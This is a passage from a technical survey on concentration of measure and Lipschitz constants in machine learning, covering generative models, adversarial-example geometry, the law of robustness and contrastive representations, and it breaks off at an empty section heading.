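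*A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) independently proves that C_P is at most 25. The exponential distribution has C_P = 4, so the best possible constant lies between 4 and 25. Zhang's Microsoft Research announcement, *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026), presents the theorem as removing a major theoretical obstacle to understanding the efficiency of randomized algorithms.

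### How the proof works, and who found it

Song and Zhang's criterion tilts the input distribution exponentially by a vector y and treats the average of f as a function of y. If, for every f, the m-th derivatives of this average at y = 0 grow no faster with m than m! · R^m times the root mean square of f, then C_P is at most a constant times R².

Bizeul and colleagues extend the limit on third moments, by induction, to joint cumulants of every order. These limits apply to the coordinates of x, but the criterion involves an arbitrary function f, so they take N independent copies of x and add one new coordinate, the sum of f over the copies divided by √N, plus a little random noise. When N is large, f affects each copy's density so weakly that the enlarged vector is still log-concave. Because the limits on cumulants hold in every dimension, they apply to the enlarged vector, including the coordinate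 that contains f.

This step, which they call suspension, was their own idea. They write that ChatGPT found most of the other proofs and ideas, and that they mostly worked on understanding the proofs and improving the exposition. They open the paper by saying that the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools", given what mathematicians already knew about convex bodies.

AI also contributed to the neighbouring results. Letwin credits ChatGPT 5.6 Pro with pointing out a special case of the key inequality. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proposed the central optimization themselves and developed the proof with several models. *A Dimension-Free Bound for the Isoperimetric Constant of Unconditional Log-Concave Measures* (Mikulincer and Zadik, 2026) had proved the conjecture shortly before for densities that stay the same when any coordinate changes sign. Mikulincer and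 Zadik spent about three weeks on an information-theoretic approach with AI models, until a model proposed a different argument based on reflecting the coordinates. A rough check of their proof gives a constant of about 10¹².

### Concentration without a Gaussian shape

With C_P = 25, a function with L = 1 has a standard deviation of at most 5 on any isotropic log-concave input. By the tail bound above, its value is within 30 of its mean with probability above 99 percent. Typical inputs in 10,000 dimensions are 141 apart, so the function does concentrate, though much less than on a standard Gaussian vector, where its value is within 3.3 of its mean, also with probability above 99 percent.

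The theorem does not imply that the output is normal. For isotropic inputs with independent coordinates, f(x) = x₁ can have any log-concave distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, it can be uniform, or it can be a shifted exponential, which has skewness 2 and a Kolmogorov distance of 0.16 from the standard normal.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof shows that the theorem determines little about the shape of the output distribution. Let w be the mean of the gradient, and split f(x) into its mean, the linear function w·x and a remainder. The linear part has variance ‖w‖². The root mean square of the remainder is at most √24 times that of ‖∇f(x) − w‖, and combining the two parts gives the constant 1 + 24 = 25. If the gradient hardly varies, the remainder is small, and f(x) has nearly the same distribution as w·x plus a constant. Whether w·x is normal depends on the direction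 w and on the data, as for any other projection.

### Independent coordinates and convex functions

Suppose the input has independent coordinates between −1 and 1, with any distributions at all. Talagrand proved that every convex function f with Lipschitz constant L then satisfies

P(|f(x) − M| ≥ α) ≤ 4 exp(−α²/16L²),

where M is a median of f(x). Convex functions include lengths, maxima and every network with one hidden ReLU layer whose output weights are all positive. Networks with output weights of both signs are usually not convex.

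The theorem fails without convexity. The standard counterexample uses the corners of a cube in 10,000 dimensions, where every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let A be the set of corners whose coordinates add up to 0 or less, which has probability just over 1/2, and let f(x) be the distance from x to A. Then f has L = 1 and median 0.

If the coordinates of x add up to s > 0, reaching A takes s/2 sign changes. Each sign change moves one coordinate by 2, so the distance from x to A is √(4 · s/2) = √(2s). The sum s has a standard deviation of 100, and for s = 100 the distance is 14.1. About 31 percent of corners lie at a distance of 10 or more from A, whereas for a standard Gaussian vector the chance of a deviation that large would be below 10⁻²¹.

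Let B be the convex set of all points of the cube, including those inside it, whose coordinates add up to 0 or less. To reach B from a corner with s = 100, one can lower each positive coordinate slightly instead of flipping a few, so the distance is only 1.4. The distance to a convex set is a convex function, so Talagrand's theorem applies to it.

Lipschitz functions on the corners still concentrate, but weakly. Lawrence Harper proved that sets like A grow more slowly than any others of the same size, so f is essentially the worst case. Its values are of order d^(1/4), while the typical distance between corners is √(2d). The ratio of the two is about 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 100 million.

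Lipschitz functions concentrate much better on a uniformly random point of the solid cube than on a random corner. The coordinates of a point in the solid cube are 2Φ(z_i) − 1 for a standard Gaussian vector z, and this map has Lipschitz constant 0.80. All Lipschitz functions of the solid cube therefore concentrate at least as well as they do for Gaussian inputs.

Independence matters as well. If a vocabulary has 50,000 words and the input for each word is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then any yes-or-no property of words is a function of the input with L = 0.71 that takes the values 0 and 1.

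### Clusters and heavy tails

Suppose the data form two equal-sized clusters of standard Gaussian noise, one centered at 50v and the other at −50v, where v is a unit vector. In 10,000 dimensions, two points are typically 141 apart if they are in the same cluster and 173 apart if they are in different clusters. Yet the function v·x, which has L = 1, is within 4 of 50 on almost all of one cluster and within 4 of −50 on almost all of the other. Its outputs have two separate peaks, and raising the dimension does not bring them together. The next section covers how steep a network must be to produce such outputs from Gaussian noise.

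Even clusters with centres at ±5v make the Poincaré constant C_P very large. The function f(x) = v·x, clipped to [−1, 1], equals 1 or −1 on all but 0.003 percent of inputs, so its variance is nearly 1 but its mean squared gradient is only 0.00003. C_P is therefore above 31,000. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 26, which for a log-concave distribution would imply that C_P is at most 25 × 26 = 650. That bound fails here because it relies on log-concavity, which rules out gaps like the one between these clusters.

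Overlap between the clusters restores the inequality. If the centres lie at ±a·v with a < 1, the mixture is strongly log-concave, with ρ at least 1 − a². Power cites a more general result by Chen, Chewi and Niles-Weed that a mixture of any number of distributions satisfies a Poincaré inequality if each component does and no two components are too far apart in chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two densities differ.

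Rescaling the data to identity covariance leaves the two centres less than 2 apart. The means of a function with L = 1 on the two clusters then differ by less than 2, and the function concentrates within each cluster, so it has Gaussian tails overall. But v·x still has two separate peaks, as in the earlier example of rescaled clusters, so rescaling restores concentration but does not make the output normal.

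Heavy tails prevent concentration in a different way. Suppose the coordinates are independent and follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, whose tails decay like 1/t³. The largest absolute value among the coordinates has L = 1. In 10,000 dimensions its median is about 18, but it exceeds 44 on 5 percent of inputs. In a million dimensions the median is 85 and the 5 percent threshold is 202, so the spread grows with the dimension.

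Concentration can fail even when no coordinate has heavy tails. In the earlier example of two spheres with squared radii d/2 and 3d/2, every coordinate is a mixture of two nearly normal variables, but in 10,000 dimensions the length ‖x‖, which has L = 1, is either about 71 or about 122. Photographs also vary in length because they vary in overall contrast.

### Images from generative networks

GAN images are concentrated by construction, as Seddik and colleagues argued, but the bound on the spread of a 1-Lipschitz function of these images is the generator's Lipschitz constant. If that constant is comparable to the distances between images, the bound is too loose to be useful.

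Seddik and colleagues address this with spectral normalization, a training method that resets the largest singular value of each weight matrix to a fixed level σ* after every step. They model the training steps as random steps of size η and show that each layer then contributes a factor of at most about √(σ*² + η²mn) to the bound on the Lipschitz constant, where m and n are the layer's input and output widths. For widths of 100, η = 0.01 and σ* = 1, this factor is √2, so the bound doubles every two layers and reaches 1,024 for 20 layers. The bound does not grow with the width if η shrinks in inverse proportion to it. Real gradient steps are not random, so the calculation makes it plausible that the Lipschitz constant stays controlled but does not measure it.

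Their theorem assumes concentration only within each class. They treat a generator conditioned on a class label as a separate generator for each class. The class means can be as far from the origin as the typical length of a data point, so the classes can be as widely separated as the clusters at ±50v. Functions that distinguish the classes then do not concentrate.

The theorem matches only the spectrum of the Gram matrix to that of a Gaussian mixture, so the outputs need not be normal. For example, the generator that maps each noise coordinate z_i to √12 · (Φ(z_i) − 1/2) has Lipschitz constant 1.38, and its outputs have mean 0 and identity covariance. By the theorem, their Gram matrix has the same limiting spectrum as that of standard Gaussian data, but each output coordinate is uniformly distributed.

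Matching spectra do not show that data concentrate, either. Large matrices of independent coin flips have the same limiting spectrum as Gaussian ones, even though their rows, which are random corners of a cube, concentrate only weakly. So the matching spectra that Seddik and colleagues found for real photographs do not show whether Lipschitz functions of photographs concentrate.

### Measuring concentration in real images

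Linear functions provide a quick test. Let v be the unit vector along which the data vary most. The function v·x has L = 1, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The mean squared distance between two random data points is twice the sum of all the eigenvalues. If v accounts for a fraction p of the total variance, the standard deviation of v·x is therefore √(p/2) times the root-mean-square distance between points.

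For raw pixels, p is about 10 percent on MNIST and 29 percent on CIFAR-10, which gives ratios of 0.22 and 0.38. If the same number of pixels were independent with equal variances, the ratios would be 0.025 and 0.013. So, relative to the distances between images, at least one very smooth function varies 9 times as much on MNIST, and 30 times as much on CIFAR-10, as it would on isotropic noise. The worst nonlinear function varies at least that much.

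To test all Lipschitz functions, one would look for the set of a given probability that gains the least probability when enlarged, which is hard to do with a finite sample. If we draw 60,000 standard Gaussian vectors in 10,000 dimensions and choose half of them, the distance to the nearest chosen vector is 0 for the chosen vectors and more than 130 for nearly all the others, even though the true distribution concentrates as strongly as any in this section. Unless the sets are restricted, every high-dimensional sample appears to lack concentration.

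In 2019, Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided this by searching only among simple sets, such as unions of a limited number of balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample size and the number of shapes grow together at suitable rates. They were testing whether concentration explains adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. If images were strongly concentrated, any classifier with a small error rate would have errors close to almost every image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found sets with about the same probability as a typical error rate, and that probability grew only modestly when the sets were expanded by the usual size of an attack. The best robust classifiers of the time were vulnerable on a much larger share of images, so concentration could not be the main cause.

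In 2021, Jack Prescott and colleagues replaced the balls with half-spaces, an idea suggested by the Gaussian case, where half-spaces grow least. The sets they found grew even more slowly than the balls, which strengthened the same conclusion.

Searches of this kind can only reveal a lack of concentration. A set that grows slowly proves that some Lipschitz function varies, but a search that finds no such set may have missed one. These searches also use the small distances of adversarial attacks, at which even a standard Gaussian vector shows little concentration. In the slowest case, enlarging a set of probability 5 percent by a distance of 0.5 raises its probability to only about 13 percent.

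## How steep must a network be to give clearly different outputs?

Smooth functions of concentrated inputs are nearly constant, so a network that sorts its inputs into clearly different groups must be steep or have inputs that don't concentrate. For standard Gaussian inputs, the isoperimetric inequality determines how steep the network must be.

### The cost of a gap

Suppose a network f turns a standard Gaussian vector into one number. Half of the outputs should be low and half high, with an interval of width m between them that is nearly empty. Say 1 percent of the outputs fall in the interval and 49.5 percent on each side. By the increasing-map result, f(x) has the same distribution as T(Z), where Z is a standard normal variable and T has slope at most L. T has to climb by m while Z goes from its 49.5th to its 50.5th percentile, that is, from −0.0125 to 0.0125. Hence

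m ≤ 0.025 L, or L ≥ 40m.

For a small fraction ε of outputs in the gap, the network needs about L ≥ 0.4m/ε, so leaving a tenth as many outputs there takes a network ten times as steep. The input dimension does not matter. A gap away from the centre requires less steepness, because a normal variable has less probability there. If the outputs split 10 to 90 instead of evenly, L = 18m is enough for ε = 0.01.

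These slopes are much steeper than the distances between inputs require. In 10,000 dimensions, two random inputs are typically 141 apart, so a function could change by 2 between them with a slope of 0.014. For a function to have a gap of width 2 in the middle of its outputs, with only 1 percent of outputs inside the gap, it needs a slope of 80 somewhere, more than 5,000 times as steep.

A network doesn't need to be steep to give clearly different outputs if its inputs already form clusters. For the two clusters centred at ±50v in the previous section, the function v·x has L = 1, and its outputs have a gap of about 92 with almost nothing inside. A network that made the same clusters from Gaussian noise would need L of at least 3,700 to leave only 1 percent of its outputs in the gap.

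### Generators that must produce separate clusters

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a general version of this calculation that holds for outputs in any number of dimensions, even when no single direction separates the clusters. They apply it to GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which both turn Gaussian noise into data with one pass through a network.

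Reproducing two overlapping clusters exactly requires an even steeper network than producing a gap does. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres at ±a has its median at 0, where its density is 0.40·e^(−a²/2). The density of f(x) at its median is at least 0.40/L, so L must be at least e^(a²/2) to match the mixture. This bound is about 90 for a = 3 and 5 × 10²¹ for a = 10.

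Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 samples from such mixtures. At a = 10, the VAE produced both peaks but put many samples between them, and the GAN missed parts of the distribution. As the centres moved apart, the Lipschitz constants of both networks were far below what an exact copy requires. Both networks put about as little probability between the peaks as their Lipschitz constants allowed, so the bound was nearly tight in practice.

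A generator of limited steepness can also avoid the gap by producing only one cluster. This happened when Salmona and colleagues used spectral normalization to keep the Lipschitz constant of the GAN's generator at or below 1. When they instead used a penalty that pushed the constant towards 5, 15 or 25, the GAN began to produce both clusters, but its training became less stable.

Salmona and colleagues show that when the true distribution has two equal clusters a distance D apart, the distribution generated by a network with Lipschitz constant L differs from it by at least Φ(D/(2L)) − 1/2 in total variation. This lower bound is 0.19 when L = D and 0.005 when L = 40D. They acknowledge that it is not tight.

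Many image generators also receive a class label. Labels are discrete, so they do not concentrate, and the generator can send different labels to different clusters without being steep in the noise. Whether natural images form well-separated clusters is an open question. Salmona and colleagues suggest that photographs of faces may not, since generators without labels produce them well.

### Heavy tails

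A finite Lipschitz constant also limits extreme outputs. Edric Tam and David Dunson tested this in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*. They trained several GANs, with different depths and noise dimensions, on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The generated samples matched the centre of the data well but contained no outliers. A GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices, from 2008 to 2024, reproduced the correlation between the indices but not the size of the largest moves.

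More data or a larger network cannot remove the limit, though a steeper network can push it further out. To match a one-dimensional Cauchy distribution up to its 99.9th percentile, about 318, the increasing map needs a slope of about 1,070. To match it up to the 99.99th percentile, the map needs a slope of about 12,600.

Log-concave noise helps only a little, because the exponential tails that it allows are still much lighter than a Cauchy tail.

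### Diffusion models

A diffusion model applies a network many times, and the Lipschitz constants of the steps multiply, so the whole map can be very steep even if each step is gentle. The mixture with centres at ±10 requires a constant of at least e⁵⁰. A sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way can reach that in a thousand steps if each step stretches distances by about 5 percent.

In Salmona and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model reproduced the two peaks with little between them, although the network it applied at each step had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator. It also kept the clusters apart when the data were noisy copies of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, which the VAE and the GAN both failed to do, but it produced the two digits in the wrong proportions.

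Samples from a diffusion model still have light tails in theory. Tam and Dunson treat the starting noise and the noise added at every step as one long Gaussian vector, and the whole sampling procedure as a Lipschitz function of it. Their bound contains the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the steps, which may be enormous but is finite, so the samples are sub-Gaussian. The diffusion model they trained on the Cauchy data also produced no outliers.

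### Errors close to most inputs

The same geometry applies to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and a classifier gets 1 percent of them wrong. The set of errors has probability Φ(−2.33), so the set of points within 2.33 of an error has probability at least Φ(0), or one half. This holds for any such classifier in any dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has length 100, so for at least half of inputs, a change of about 2 percent of that length is enough to cause a mistake.

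The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as accuracy improves. With one error in a million, half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 of an error. But a change this small has to go in the right direction to reach one. If the errors are the inputs with w·x above 2.33, for some unit vector w, a random step of length 2.33 in 10,000 dimensions typically changes w·x by only 0.023.

Researchers have used concentration of measure to explain adversarial examples. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search along the inner sphere, starting from random points, found errors at a mean distance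 of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

By the isoperimetric inequality, the mean distance to an error on the inner sphere is at most about Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√d. For one error in 10 million, this bound is 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and their errors were nearly as far away as the bound allows. So on these data, a different design could not have moved the errors much further away without also reducing the error rate.

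This argument does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One of the three designs, a network that squares its hidden units, learned the task perfectly when trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires, although Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to perfect classifiers. They scale every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, so that an image is a point in a solid cube. A map with Lipschitz constant 0.40 turns a standard Gaussian vector into a uniformly random point of this cube, so if a set fills half of the cube, at most 0.6 percent of the volume lies farther than 1 from it. Suppose the classifier assigns a class's label to at most half of the cube. If the images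 in that class were spread evenly over the cube, more than 99 percent of them would be misclassified already or lie within 1 of a point with a different label. A distance of 1 is small here, since two random points of the cube are about 23 apart when images have 3,072 pixel values.

Real classes are not spread evenly. If the density of a class is at most U times the uniform density, the share of its images that are safe is at most 0.6 percent times U. If each of 3,072 values used only 99.8 percent of its range, U would be 0.998^(−3,072), or about 470. The bound would then exceed 100 percent, so every image could be safe.

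### Do real images escape the argument?

Shafahi and colleagues noted this exception themselves and proved that dimension alone does not make images easier to attack. If you enlarge the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the dimension quadruples, but the best possible classifier can withstand changes exactly twice as long, and the images also double in length. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The photographs were far easier to attack, a difference they attributed to the greater variety within each class. They called the question in their title "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data and on how one measures a change.

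*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) reverses the argument and derives what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. Suppose the inputs lie in the unit ball, and call a point safe if no change of length up to ε alters the classifier's answer there. For each class, the safe points enlarged by ε still fit in the region with that label. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the safe points then fill at most (1 − ε)^d of the ball, which is about 10^(−141) for ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072. So a robust classifier can exist only if some class puts most of its probability on a set of tiny volume. The paper calls such a class "concentrated", which is almost the opposite of what the word means in "concentration of measure". Later authors prefer "localized".

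The measurements in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), described in the previous section, also pointed to causes other than the geometry of the data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues looked for localization directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026). They took photographs of vegetable seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images, each at several resolutions, and computed the volume of the smallest box along the principal axes of each class. The volume shrank like e^(−λd), and λ grew with the resolution, rising for the seeds from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With values like these, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. The estimates are rough, because the researchers had to expand as few as 300 photographs per class into 30,000 altered copies.

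Localization makes robust classifiers possible, but training may not find them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks, including some trained to resist attacks, and found that they needed smaller changes per pixel to fool the networks as the resolution rose. For one undefended seed classifier, the mean squared change that fooled it on 90 percent of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. But the total length of the change doubled from 0.15 to 0.29, because the number of input values grew 39-fold. If the network had treated the larger images like enlarged copies of the smaller ones, the length would have grown 6.25-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture causes the slower growth.

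Fawzi and colleagues argued in 2018 that when a smooth generator makes images from Gaussian noise, any classifier of those images has adversarial examples. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and the classifier misclassifies 1 percent of the images, at least half of the images lie within 2.33L of a misclassified one. But a generator that keeps two equally likely classes a distance m apart, with 1 percent of its images in between, has L of at least 40m. The bound of 2.33L is then at least 93m, far more than the distance between the classes, so it does not rule out a robust classifier.

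### The law of robustness

A network must also be steep if it memorizes random labels with too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this in 2021. Suppose there are n data points in d dimensions, scaled to a typical length of 1, and that the labels contain some noise. If a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

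√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Having as many parameters as data points is generally enough to fit the labels, but this requires L of order √d. To fit them with L of order 1, a model needs about nd parameters. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 150 million.

The proof applies concentration to one fixed function f, with random labels of +1 and −1. If the mean of f is at most 0, f reaches 1 with probability at most about exp(−d/2L²). If the mean is positive, the same bound applies to −1. About half of the points have the label that is hard to reach, so f fits all the labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/4L²). A model with p parameters of reasonable size can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again up to logarithms in the exponent. For one of these functions to fit, e^p must be at least comparable to exp(nd/4L²), which gives the law.

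The theorem also covers inputs that don't concentrate as a whole but come from a mixture of many concentrated distributions, such as clustered data, because the model still has to fit the label noise within each cluster. The noise assumption matters because, without noise, a small model might be able to represent a smooth function that labels everything correctly.

The law applies only to a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its mean squared gradient is exponentially small, by changing only very near the data points. Such a function would be nearly constant on new inputs, despite its large Lipschitz constant.

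They also compared the law with experiments, a comparison they call "highly speculative". If the MNIST digits have between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, the law predicts that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. For the ImageNet photographs, they estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than robust models had at the time.

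*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers. A classifier with far fewer than nd parameters that fits its data must be steep or make low-confidence predictions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Wu and colleagues proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for any data in a bounded region. For a million points in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.005, so the law's strength in high dimensions comes almost entirely from concentration.

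The proof fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because one can then no longer count the functions by counting settings of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds with no limit on the weights, so that a network with m hidden units has L of at least order √(n/m). In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved this for ReLU and all other piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor.

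Shmalo counts functions instead of weights. A two-layer ReLU network is a linear function plus terms of the form α·ReLU(u·x − t), with unit vectors u. Each term has a kink along one hyperplane. At a typical point there, no other term has a kink, so the slope across the hyperplane jumps by exactly α. The slope is at most L on both sides, so |α| is at most 2L, however large the original weights were. This bound limits how many noticeably different functions the network can represent, so the earlier argument works. Smooth activations such as tanh have no kinks, so the argument does not apply to them, and the conjecture remains open for them in general.

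### How steep are trained networks?

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so researchers bound it from both sides. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used the largest gradient norm at any training input as a lower bound and the product of the layers' operator norms as an upper bound. (For a network with many outputs, the gradient is a matrix, measured by its operator norm.) On a toy problem with two input dimensions, the bounds were 136 and 389. A search over a million points gave 144, close to the lower bound.

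The gap between the bounds is much larger in large networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, trained on ImageNet, the bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. An upper bound that overestimates by a factor of 6.3 at each layer would be enough to produce that gap. The lower bound appears to be more realistic. Khromov and Singh looked for steeper places in a similar 18-layer network by blending the 1,000 images with the largest gradients, and the gradients grew by less than a factor of two.

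The product of norms combines worst cases that do not occur together, as in the earlier example of two matrices that undo each other's scaling. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that it also ignores what the activation function does, since it has to hold for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1. For example, the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) has two weight matrices of norm √2, so the product is 2, but the function is |x₁|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. With the absolute value in place of ReLU, the same weights would give 2|x₁|, and the bound would be exact.

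Training makes networks steeper. In a fully connected network with 256 units per layer, Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound on steepness grew 63-fold between random initialization and the end of training. When they trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, the measured steepness rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as they grew wider, in line with the law of robustness.

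Standard transformers, the networks behind language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant because their attention layers multiply inputs together. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and limited the weights during training so that they could certify a bound.

| Network | Data | Accuracy | Certified bound on L |
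|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, constrained | CIFAR-10 | 45% | 15.2 |
| Fully connected, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 45% | 7,618.8 |
| Small transformer, constrained | Shakespeare | 60% | below 2 |
| 145-million-parameter transformer, constrained | Internet text | 21.2% | below 10 |
| The same, with looser constraints | Internet text | 39.4% | 10²⁶⁴ |

The unconstrained baseline also reached 39.4 percent on internet text. The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is a product over layers, and the network operates far from that value. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the constrained network kept more of its accuracy under attack than the ordinary one.

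A Lipschitz constant means little without the scale of the inputs. If pixels are rescaled from 0–1 to 0–255 and the first layer is adjusted to keep the outputs the same, the network's constant becomes 255 times smaller. The law of robustness gives √(nd/p) for inputs of length 1, but √(n/p) for standard Gaussian inputs, whose length is about √d.

Newhouse and colleagues measure inputs and outputs by the root mean square of their coordinates instead of their length. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, multiplying their bounds by √(10/3,072), or 0.057, converts them to ordinary distances. The two CIFAR-10 bounds then become 0.87 and 435. A change of length 0.5 in the input therefore moves the constrained network's output by at most 0.43, while the certified limit for the ordinary network is 217.

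## Can a training objective make representations Gaussian?

A network's representation of an input is the vector it computes just before its final step, such as the 512 numbers that the last layer of an image classifier turns into class scores. Training can push the distribution of representations towards a particular shape, whatever the inputs look like. Some training methods produce or impose a nearly Gaussian distribution, for reasons that have little to do with the network's smoothness.

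### Contrastive training

Contrastive training needs no labels. It makes two altered views of each item, for example two random crops of a photograph, and trains an encoder to give those views similar representations and to give different items dissimilar ones. The usual loss is InfoNCE. Scale every representation to length 1, let u_i and v_i be the representations of the two views of item i in a batch of N items, and choose a positive number τ, the temperature. The loss is the average over i of

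−log( exp(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i·v_j/τ) ).

With N = 256 and τ = 0.1, an encoder that maps every item to the same point has a loss of log 256, or about 5.5. If the two views of each item have inner product 0.9 and unrelated items have inner product 0, the loss is 0.03.

Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola showed in 2020 that for large batches the loss, minus log N, approaches

−α E[u·v] + E_u log E_w exp(α u·w),

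where α = 1/τ, u and v come from two views of one item, and w comes from an unrelated item. The first term measures alignment, the agreement between views. The second is smallest when the representations are spread uniformly over the unit sphere. If training reached that uniform distribution, each coordinate would be nearly normal in high dimensions, by the Maxwell–Poincaré fact.

### If alignment reaches a plateau

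Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026), in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, give two arguments that the optimum is uniform. Both start from a ceiling on alignment. The original item determines some share of the variance of any feature of a view, and the random alteration accounts for the rest. Let η² be the largest such share for any feature, and let m be the mean representation. Then

E[u·v] ≤ η² + (1 − η²)‖m‖².

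For example, if each view is 0.6 times a standard Gaussian vector plus independent noise of variance 0.64, η² is 0.36.

In the first argument, Betser and colleagues assume that alignment stops improving at a fixed value below this ceiling. The alignment term is then a constant, so the loss is lowest when the uniformity term is, which happens at the uniform distribution. By a bound of Diaconis and Freedman, any k coordinates, multiplied by √d, are then within a total variation distance of 2(k + 3)/(d − k − 3) from k independent standard normal variables, which is 0.03 for one coordinate in 256 dimensions. InfoNCE does not depend on the lengths of the unscaled representations, so for those Betser and colleagues also assume that the representations lie in a thin shell.

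The proof relies mostly on the assumption that alignment plateaus. In Betser and colleagues' experiments with linear encoders, alignment leveled off early while uniformity kept improving. But the proof needs alignment to have the same value for every distribution it compares, including the uniform one, and they concede in their appendix that alignment may not be able to reach the plateau value under the uniform distribution.

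*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets alignment vary over the sphere and finds a different optimum. Let U(z) be minus the average similarity between a representation at z and its partner view. For fixed U, the optimal density is proportional to exp(−U(z)/τ). With τ = 0.1, the density is e² ≈ 7.4 times as high where the average similarity is 0.2 higher. The optimum is uniform only if alignment is equally good everywhere, which is close to what the plateau argument assumes.

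### If a small regulariser is added

The second argument drops the plateau and adds two terms to the loss, a penalty on the squared length of the representations and a reward for their entropy, both with weight β. Their sum is, up to a constant, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the representations and a Gaussian. The added terms therefore produce part of the Gaussian shape, and they alone determine the distribution of the lengths.

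A very small weight β can be enough to make the directions uniform. A distribution with mean m can gain at most α(1 − η²)‖m‖² from better alignment, and its divergence from the uniform distribution is at least C(d − 1)‖m‖², for a universal constant C. So the uniform distribution is optimal if β is at least α(1 − η²)/(C(d − 1)), which goes to zero as d grows. The lower bound on the divergence comes from Lévy's inequality, because the uniform distribution has almost no probability away from the equator perpendicular to m. The proof therefore applies concentration of measure to linear functions on the sphere, not to the encoder.

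This argument also assumes that a uniform distribution can reach the alignment ceiling η², at least as d grows. Under the uniform distribution, the d coordinates are uncorrelated, and E[u·v] is the average share of their variance that the original item determines. The assumption therefore requires d uncorrelated features that are all about as stable as the most stable feature of the data. This is easy to satisfy if every view still identifies its original, because then η² = 1 and an encoder that assigns each original a random point on the sphere is optimal, although its representations would be useless for recognition.

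Betser and colleagues allow the encoder to be any measurable function, which is almost no restriction. Such a function could take a single uniformly random number, distribute its decimal digits among 256 sequences, and convert each sequence into a standard normal variable. The output would be an exact Gaussian vector in 256 dimensions. No Lipschitz function can do this, because a Lipschitz function cannot raise the dimension of a set. The regularised argument rules out every Lipschitz encoder when the data occupy fewer than d dimensions, because the representations then have entropy minus infinity and the penalty is infinite for any positive β.

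The loss may also favour the uniform distribution only slightly unless the temperature τ is low. Suppose an encoder with perfect alignment sends items evenly to the 2d points at distance 1 from the origin along the coordinate axes. In 256 dimensions, each coordinate is exactly 0 for 99.6 percent of items. At τ = 0.5 the uniformity term is 0.0107 for this encoder and 0.0078 for the uniform distribution. At τ = 0.1 the values are 3.8 and 0.2.

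### What the experiments found

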